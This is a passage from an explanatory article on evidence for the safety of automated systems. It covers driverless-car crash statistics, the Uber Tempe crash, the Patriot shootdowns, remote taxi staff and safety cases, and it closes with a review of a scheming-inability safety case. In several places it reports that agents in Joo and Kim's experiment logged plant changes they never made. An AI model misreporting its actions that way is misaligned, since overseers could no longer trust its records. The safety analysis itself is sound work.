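- **The conditions stay the same.** Thirty good years with one supplier's feed are weak evidence about another's.
- **The exposure is independent.** If all 30 plants run through the same mild year, none of them has tested the agent in a heatwave.

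Somebody also has to notice every error. In Joo and Kim's experiment, agents reported changes they had not made, so the owner should count errors using the plant's instruments, not the agent's log.

### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

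That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A company would need to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate of about that size to within 20 per cent. It would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a car 20 per cent safer than human drivers is safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release and would need other evidence too.

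In an exchange on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones called RAND's assumption of 100 cars silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking how to justify putting the cars on the road in the first place. A fleet of 100,000 is already there, and the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Similarly, aviation regulators can see from past statistics that most types of large airliner have been safe, but they must decide whether to certify a new type before it has any statistics.

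### Extreme reliability

Even a large fleet cannot provide enough operating experience to show that the most critical equipment is safe. A requirement for software to fail less than once in a billion hours prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The 1993 paper examined how much a period of safe operation should change engineers' existing confidence in a system. It found that the few thousand hours an aircraft can fly before certification add almost nothing to confidence that such a requirement has been met.

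Suppose the reactor's owner thinks the plant is equally likely to meet its target of one runaway in 100,000 years or to be 100 times worse. Ten years then pass without a runaway. The chance of this is 99.99 per cent if the plant meets the target and 99 per cent if it is 100 times worse, so the owner's confidence that it meets the target should rise only from 50 per cent to 50.2 per cent. Almost all of that confidence still has to come from the design and analysis. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that those kinds of evidence could justify such extreme claims either.

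Testing the parts of a system separately takes far less time, but their failure rates can be multiplied together only if their failures are unrelated. If two separately written programs each fail once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Engineers can test each program for the necessary 90,000 hours by running ten copies for a year. But to confirm by testing that the failures are unrelated, they would have to watch for joint failures, which takes about 3 billion hours again. Bloomfield and Rushby have doubts about paired vision systems for the same reason.

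IEC 61508 is the standard that defines the safety integrity levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at level 4, but also states that such tests can very rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Waymo's record

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rates between automated and human drivers. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. It reported 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94 per cent. That works out at about 3 crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers.

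Three crashes is a small number and may partly reflect luck. If Waymo's true average over that distance were 8.8 crashes, it would have three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. If the average were 0.6, three or more would be equally rare. Compared with the human figure of 50, these averages give a 95 per cent interval of 82 to 99 per cent for the reduction in crashes. Even at the low end of that interval, the human figure would have to be almost six times too high for the difference to disappear.

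By the end of June, Waymo had reached 271.3 million miles, with a 95 per cent reduction, or 55 fewer crashes than expected. This implies about 3 crashes where about 58 were expected, so the count apparently did not rise in the latest 50 million miles. It may still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as unknown until the report arrives.

The results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists all three as 100 per cent reductions. In Los Angeles, it drove 67 million miles without such a crash, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its crash rate at 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it drove only 8.6 million miles, which gives a limit of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo's cars in Atlanta could therefore be more prone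 to serious-injury crashes than human drivers and still have this record.

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of traffic in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. The human and Waymo figures both include crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved.

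Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes when it compares its cars with human drivers, because counting crashes would make its cars look worse than they are. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but its rate would look twice as high when compared with one crash in 200 miles.

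People also fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human crash rate for injuries of any severity. Without this correction, the reduction it reports in those crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo doesn't correct the rate for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

### Objections to the comparison

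Waymo's own staff produced much of this research. The company replies that it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download its mileage data and match its crashes to federal reports. Outside researchers working with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, have also done their own analysis. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

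Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of crashes causing injury was 81 per cent lower. The judgements were subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each. The study assessed crashes independently but relied on Waymo for the mileage.

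The human benchmark matters most in San Francisco, which supplies more than half of the serious-injury crashes that Waymo's method predicts for human drivers. Before correcting for unreported crashes, Waymo puts the human injury rate there at about 4.6 per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. In Phoenix, both methods give 1.3. The San Francisco figures probably differ because Waymo gives extra weight to dense central districts, while the IIHS study averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is more suitable in principle, but much of the result depends on that one adjustment. The IIHS study found that Waymo had only 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco.

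The comparison is also with the average driver, not a careful one. Waymo replies that it is measuring its cars' effect on current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. This suggests that modern vehicles explain little of the difference, but it doesn't separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

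Many Waymo cars have nobody inside to be hurt, including 31 of the 64 in the IIHS study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes that involved an airbag deployment, a tow or a significant injury. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. This comparison covers only how severe crashes are once they happen, so it doesn't mean that 42 per cent of Waymo's overall advantage disappears. Waymo points out that people outside an empty car can still be hurt, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes, whether or not anyone was aboard.

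The table applies rough, deliberately harsh corrections to the June figures. Doubling Waymo's crashes to allow for empty cars is a harsher correction than Jang's results suggest is needed.

| Correction | Human crashes predicted | Waymo crashes | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Lower San Francisco's human rate to match the IIHS ratio | 35 | 3 | 91% (75 to 98) |
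| Halve all human rates, to represent careful drivers | 29 | 3 | 90% (70 to 98) |
| Double Waymo's crashes, to allow for empty cars | 58 | 6 | 90% (77 to 96) |
| All three | 17.5 | 6 | 66% (25 to 87) |

Even with all three corrections, Waymo's cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than the human drivers. The cars are therefore very likely safer on the streets where they operate, though the true advantage could be much smaller than 95 per cent.

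That conclusion does not extend to freeways. Both Waymo and IIHS excluded freeways for human drivers too, so the omission doesn't bias the comparison. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare. In August 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless testing on freeways in Dallas, where it will need new evidence. The cities in the data also get almost no snow. The figures leave out dangerous behaviour that hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

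Fatal crashes are still too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in the study's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about six, so Waymo would need to have had at most one to show a lower rate.

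Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to give a separate result on deaths. It cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But such a simulation includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal a new kind of failure, such as the Cruise taxi driving on with a woman underneath. A fault that killed someone once in 300 million miles could easily not have appeared in Waymo's record yet.

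The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal practice in vehicle-safety research and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Combining versions is reasonable for judging the programme as a whole, but an update could make the newest version less safe, and a version with only a few million miles has almost no serious-injury data of its own.

### Other companies

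American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal government, but not how far the cars have driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate for the others. The reports include ten crashes serious enough to report to the police for the driverless-taxi company Zoox, but without its mileage, nobody can tell whether that is a good or bad record.

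The IIHS researchers found 41 reportable crashes in Cruise's driverless operation. If Cruise's figure of more than five million miles refers to the same driving, the rate was up to eight crashes per million miles, six times Waymo's. But most of those crashes were in San Francisco, where human drivers' crash rates are also high by Waymo's method. This crude estimate gives reason to doubt that Cruise matched Waymo, but it cannot show whether Cruise was worse than human drivers on the same streets.

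Tesla has too few driverless miles to support any such conclusion. 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the American site Electrek, puts the total at about 380,000 by late July 2026. At the average human rate in the IIHS study, that distance would produce 1.5 reportable crashes. Even if Tesla had no reportable crashes, the upper limit on its rate would be 7.9 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. Tesla's customers drive much further with its driver-assistance software switched on, but a person supervises the software on those miles, so they do not show what would happen without that person.

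Jang compares the kinds of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which can be done without mileage figures. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them. The comparison can help find weaknesses, but a fleet could have the same pattern and still crash ten times as often as human drivers.

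The federal data can also mislead anyone comparing companies. For 2021 to 2024, a search for crashes with no driver or operator finds 455 involving Waymo and one involving anyone else, because Cruise listed a remote operator for its driverless cars. Counting tows overstates how severe crashes are, because companies often tow a lightly damaged car that can no longer drive itself.

Waymo's record is not evidence about another company's software, even if both have the same official level of automation. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system classed, like Waymo's, as able to drive without supervision in set conditions (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). In simulation and on a test track, it showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as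 often as an average human driver. Test results are not directly comparable with a record on public roads, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the difference in method.

### Plants and weapons

Plant owners cannot collect evidence the way Waymo does. Fifty plants using the reactor agent would have to run for 6,000 years without a runaway to confirm the target directly. Owners can instead count smaller events, such as the agent's errors, which are frequent enough to measure. Technicians can also test the trip deliberately. If each of the 50 plants tested it once a month, they would complete 300 tests in six months.

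The owner still has to show that the safeguards fail independently. The target allows at most one in 1,000 of the agent's errors to come from a thermometer it shares with the trip. Showing this by counting would mean observing 3,000 errors without finding one caused by the shared thermometer, which would take 60 years even across 50 plants. Installing a second thermometer and inspecting the wiring is much quicker. For rare plant accidents, operating experience can therefore support individual figures in the calculation, but the evidence that the safeguards are separate has to come from the design.

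For weapons, even the individual figures are hard to obtain. To show that the ship's gun picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, a navy would need 3,000 realistic engagements without a mistake. Sixty successful live trials would show only that the rate is below 5 per cent. Peacetime patrols provide some evidence. While the gun is locked, its software can track thousands of passing airliners, and the crew can check whether it ever classifies one as a missile. But those airliners fly normally and nobody is jamming the radar, so in a war the navy would have to start counting again from zero.

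## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

When companies lack complete evidence that an agent is safe, they often assign a person to catch its mistakes. That person needs time to act, accurate information, enough skill and the authority to intervene. The table compares four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action, like an operator who accepts each new set-point | As long as the process can wait | Often only what the agent displays | Enough to work out the right answer without the agent | Full, but every refusal slows production |
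| Watching, with power to stop, like the safety driver in a test car | Seconds | A direct view of the road, but not of what the car is about to do | Fades while the machine does the work | Full |
| Answering when the machine asks, like a driverless taxi's remote staff | Seconds or more, if the machine can wait safely | Video and the machine's question | Training in each kind of request | Usually limited to advice |
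| Reviewing afterwards | Days | Full records, if they are accurate | Investigation | Can correct or withdraw the agent, but cannot undo the harm |

Having an operator approve each action works badly when there are many actions, even though it seems the strictest arrangement. The reactor agent sends about 526,000 set-points a year. An operator on duty for a fifth of the year would have to approve about 105,000 of them and would see a dangerous one about once in five years, by which time pressing "accept" would be a habit. A supervisor who reviews actions afterwards may be misled by the agent's own reports. Joo and Kim's agents, for example, reported changes to an air-handling plant that they had never made.

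### How far a machine gets while a person reacts

Suppose a remote supervisor is watching a car that travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The video and the supervisor's command together take half a second to cross the network, and the supervisor takes two seconds to react. The car covers 37.5 metres before its brakes come on. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs another 14 metres to stop, for a total of about 52 metres. A computer in the car that responds in half a second would stop it in about 22 metres. If someone stepped out 30 metres ahead, the computer could stop the car in time but the supervisor could not.

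Two seconds is also optimistic for someone who has not been driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency and no deadline. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but a designer still has to allow for the slow ones.

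The reactor's operator has four minutes, but can use only part of that time to respond. Suppose the temperature takes one minute to reach the alarm limit, and extra cooling takes two minutes to work. The operator then has one minute to notice the alarm, decide that it is real, find the cause and act. If the thermometer is fouled, the alarm may not sound at all.

The chemical industry's standard guide to deciding which safeguards to count is *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety. In one example, an operator has ten minutes to carry out a simple, well-documented action after a clear signal, and the guide assumes that the operator fails once in 10 demands. A reactor operator with only four minutes has much less time than that, so the reactor's owner should not count the operator as a protection layer.

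The owner has a motive to count an operator as a layer of protection anyway, because an operator who failed on one demand in 10 would be the extra layer the reactor needs to meet its target. But an operator who failed on nine demands in 10 would reduce runaways only from one in 10,000 years to one in about 11,000.

### Why people miss rare failures

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, along with the job of watching the machine. Operators get less practice, yet they have to take over in unusual conditions, when skill matters most. Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even motivated people lost attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happened.

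*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch an automatic system's failures while doing other tasks. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they were supposed to catch any faults it missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, after about 20 minutes they were much worse at catching missed faults than people whose system varied between high and low reliability. When watching for faults was their only task, they did it well. An operator who has to run the rest of a plant while supervising an agent is in the harder position of doing several tasks at once.

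People tend to check an automatic system too little when it usually works, which researchers call complacency. Automation bias is a related error, in which people accept the machine's answer over their own judgement. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists graded breast scans alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced did so 80 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. All of them were experts in the task they were checking, and none had a four-minute deadline.

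These experiments can only measure how people respond to fairly frequent failures, because a session with no failures yields no data. An agent that errs once a year is probably harder to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed research on automation monitoring and found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Making an agent more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain.

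### The Uber accident

The NTSB's review was part of its investigation of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, published as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, with an employee at the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency. At 9.58 pm, the car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road with working street lights, away from any crosswalk.

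| Seconds before or after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 before | The operator looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 before | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is doing 44 mph. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 before | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 before | The software classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 before | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her. |
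| 1.2 before | It classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering round her is no longer possible. |
| About 1 before | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 before | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow gently. |
| 0.02 before | The operator takes the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph. |
| 0.7 after | The operator brakes. |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her movement, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

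The software then waited a second after recognising the emergency. Uber had feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it suppressed braking during that second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the second began, and the alarm came when the car was about 12 feet away. If the maximum permitted braking still could not prevent a crash, the software was designed not to apply it just to reduce the impact.

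The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and begin to respond. Two seconds is no longer than the reaction time assumed earlier, so an attentive operator might have prevented the crash or only made it less severe.

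Uber had also removed or neglected safeguards that might have helped. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

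The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that naming the operator as the cause is misleading because her loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 uneventful laps of the route. She did choose to watch a television show, and a more careful employee would not have. But Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the previous year, so it had good reason to expect that another would. Human supervision is a weak safeguard when the supervisor can be expected to fail, regardless of who is to blame.

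### The Patriot shootdowns

The supervisor in Tempe was not looking, whereas crews of the American Patriot air-defence system were alert but trusted what it reported. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the US Army's study of what had gone wrong.

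The Patriot air-defence system can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects could be misidentified as missiles. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely, and the Army at first advised against using the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

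In March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and killed both men aboard. To get a second look before each launch, commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned the launchers to ready.

Days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which any launcher made ready would fire. A missile flew towards the false target, locked on to a US Navy F-18 with its own seeker and killed the pilot. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in the war were attacks on friendly aircraft.

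An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley disagrees, because the crews had done what their training taught them. The Army had told them to trust the system and had drilled them in fixed procedures rather than in questioning what the system reported. After the 1991 war, it had also cut their training and used less experienced crews. Hawley had warned of these dangers in a 1992 paper. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Patriot's maker, Raytheon, has advertised the system's human override. However, the override was of little use to people who did not know they needed it.

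The standby order was a poor safeguard because it made the same familiar command have a different effect. A separate "fire" command would have kept preparing to shoot distinct from shooting. Hawley complains more broadly that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence a decision. American policy required "positive human control", but in his experience this could mean little more than having someone sit at the console.

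### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies have mostly avoided asking people to watch for danger. Their remote staff give advice when a car's software requests help deciding how to proceed, but the software keeps control of the driving. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Nobody could watch 43 cars at once, so the system depends on each car's software detecting when it needs help.

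Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how their remote staff work. Waymo replied that its cars' requests to staff range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. A car often resolves its question before anyone answers, and it can reject the answer. About half the agents are in the Philippines, while a more senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Messages take about 150 milliseconds each way from the American centres and 250 from abroad, and getting an answer takes seconds in total. That would be too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car.

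The other companies have similar arrangements but differ in what staff may do. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, limits its staff to advice and has them work 12-hour shifts. Tesla's staff may drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. With the same half-second delay and two-second reaction, a car at that speed would travel 11 metres before it began to brake.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles. Waymo's staffing gives only a loose upper limit on that rate. Its cars drove about four million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. If every agent answered one request a minute without a break, staff would help once every six miles. The true rate, which determines how much staff mistakes matter, is presumably much lower,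 but outsiders cannot calculate it.

One such mistake occurred in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a human agent in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's findings are preliminary. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation of such incidents in November.

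Markey's office suggests that a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence may have contributed. Neither seems likely, since the bus was standing still and the agent was in Michigan. The car's behaviour is more troubling, because every company told the senator that its cars would reject unsafe advice, but this car had stopped safely and then accepted advice to do something illegal. A car requests help when its software is uncertain, which is also when it is least able to detect bad advice.

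Remote staff are more useful once a car has stopped and can wait for them. When a Waymo car struck a child, who reported minor injuries, it stopped in its lane almost at once. According to the NTSB, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman moved without waiting for its remote staff. But Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without a remote worker's confirmation. Pulling over without confirmation is safe only if the car can reliably establish that nobody is trapped.

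### Measures that help

The best-supported measure is to ensure that the human supervisor is not the last safeguard. After the Tempe accident, Uber left the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed how its software predicted movement. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Volvo's 20 simulations also support this measure, as does a British track test in which a standard Volvo either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

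A machine that sends a question to a human supervisor should also stay in a safe state until it gets a reliable answer. In Austin, the car could have stayed stopped until a second human agent agreed that the bus's signals were off, or until the stop arms folded. Both agents would be looking at the same video, so they might still make the same mistake. Waiting would cause some delay at school buses.

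There is weaker evidence that measures to keep people attentive work. Uber put a second person back in its cars, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed the second person and the camera as a start, but did not measure their effect. A camera can more easily detect a driver looking at a phone than one who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

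Training helps if it includes cases where the machine is wrong. Since 2003, the Army has taught Patriot crews to question the system's identifications and has rehearsed incidents like the two shootdowns. But Hawley reports that crews still make similar errors in tests when they meet a situation they have not practised. Plant operators also need practice at running the process by hand, because reliance on AI can erode that skill, as CISA and its partners warn.

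Controls have to suit the people who will use them. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military software causes more accidents when operators first try it in final testing, because by then it is too late to change a confusing design. An early trial with real crews could have revealed that selecting "ready" would make the system fire. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service.

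Owners can also measure how well their supervisors perform. In a plant where a hazard takes 20 minutes to develop instead of four, the owner might reasonably count the operator as a safeguard that fails once in 10 demands. To check that figure, engineers could occasionally, without warning, show the crew a false set-point that cannot reach the real controller, and record whether anyone stops it in time. By the rule of three, 30 tests without a miss would support a failure rate below one in 10. The tests need to be rare enough that the crew does not expect them, and at one a fortnight, 30 tests would take more than a year.

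## Writing the safety case and having it checked

The reactor's owner now has a hazard analysis, wiring drawings, test results, error counts and records of how well operators respond. None of these shows by itself that the plant is safe enough. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the idea to the 1970s, when engineers began to explain how a system's design, checks and tests together make it safe. Some industries are now legally required to write safety cases.

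### Claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the trip fails no more than once in 100 demands". Evidence is a record of something people observed, such as 300 tests in which the trip worked. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. An assumption is something else that must be true for the argument to hold, such as that each test sets off the trip in the way a real runaway would. If technicians test the trip by pressing a button that bypasses its thermometer, 300 successes are no evidence that the trip works when the thermometer is fouled.

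A safety case must break a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be strict, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. For example, a claim that a test programme is sound might rest on three smaller claims: the engineers can tell a pass from a failure, they followed a sound procedure, and they tested the software that is in use. These are enough only if nothing else could have spoiled the tests, so that assumption needs evidence too. Requiring strict steps makes such gaps easier to find.

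Evidence also has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure compares how likely the evidence (e) would be if the claim (c) were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. A reactor 100 times worse than its target is almost as likely to go ten years without a runaway as one that meets the target, so this evidence scores only 0.005. A trip that fails once in 100 demands has a 60.5 per cent chance of passing fifty tests without a failure, compared with 0.5 per cent for a trip that fails once in 10, so fifty passes score 0.98. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby would rather grade evidence as low, medium or high than calculate a score, but it is still worth asking how much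 more likely each item of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

### A short case for the reactor

Suppose the owner has added an independent run-time monitor as the extra protection layer. The top claim is that the reactor, while inside its operating domain, has no more than one fatal runaway in 100,000 years. The owner divides this claim into five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence, and where it comes from | Assumption that would defeat the claim if false |
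|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** the owner knows which commands can cause a runaway | STPA by process engineers and operators; plant records; simulator searches that found no new cause | The reaction behaves in the full-sized vessel as it did in the laboratory |
| **Protection:** the trip and relief valve each fail no more than once in 100 demands, and the monitor no more than once in 10 | 300 trip tests and 30 monitor tests by technicians; the valve maker's test records; the designers' wiring drawings | The safeguards fail independently of each other and of the agent |
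| **Agent:** it makes no more than one dangerous error a year | Three reactor-years of supervised trials without one, counted from the plant's instruments | Future feed, weather and equipment resemble those in the trials |
| **Supervision:** safety does not depend on an operator catching an error within four minutes | A risk calculation that gives the operator no credit; drills in which staff run the plant without the agent | Nobody switches off a safeguard to keep production going |
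| **Change control:** the agent and plant in use are the ones engineers tested | Version records from the supplier; locks on updates; repeat tests after each change | The supplier and the maintenance staff report every change |

The assumption that the safeguards are independent is the one most likely to invalidate the whole case. For example, a thermometer shared by the agent and the trip could make runaways eleven times as frequent, even if every test result in the table were correct.

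The case depends much less on the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety cases as taking more or less "credit" for the reliability of AI components. Here the owner claims only that the agent errs no more than once a year, and three reactor-years without an error can support that claim. Without other safeguards, the agent itself would have to meet the reactor's target, and no practical trial could show that it did.

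### Recording doubts and answering them

Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, treats the search for reasons to doubt a case as part of writing it. They call these reasons defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true but shows that the evidence does not establish it. A reviewer might raise these three against the reactor case:

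- **The cooling pump fails once in ten years.** The five claims cover only runaways that the agent starts. Pump failures push the total slightly above the target, so the top claim is false. The owner could install a better monitor that fails once in 20 demands, which gives one runaway in about 182,000 years. Supporting that figure takes 60 successful monitor tests instead of 30.
- **The supplier updated the agent halfway through the trials.** The owner has to continue the trials until the new version has three error-free reactor-years of its own.
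- **One technician calibrates all the thermometers.** The owner can assign a different technician to each. They still follow the same manual, which might contain a mistake, so some doubt remains.

The owner may accept the remaining doubt about the manual, but only after estimating how much it matters and recording who accepted it and why. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its writers have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

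Developers sometimes omit this step. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacks the ability to pursue hidden goals. The company had listed important defeaters and maintained that the case would hold for the near future, but it did not quantify the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers suggest that an assessor estimate the remaining risk before reading the developer's estimate, to avoid being swayed by it.

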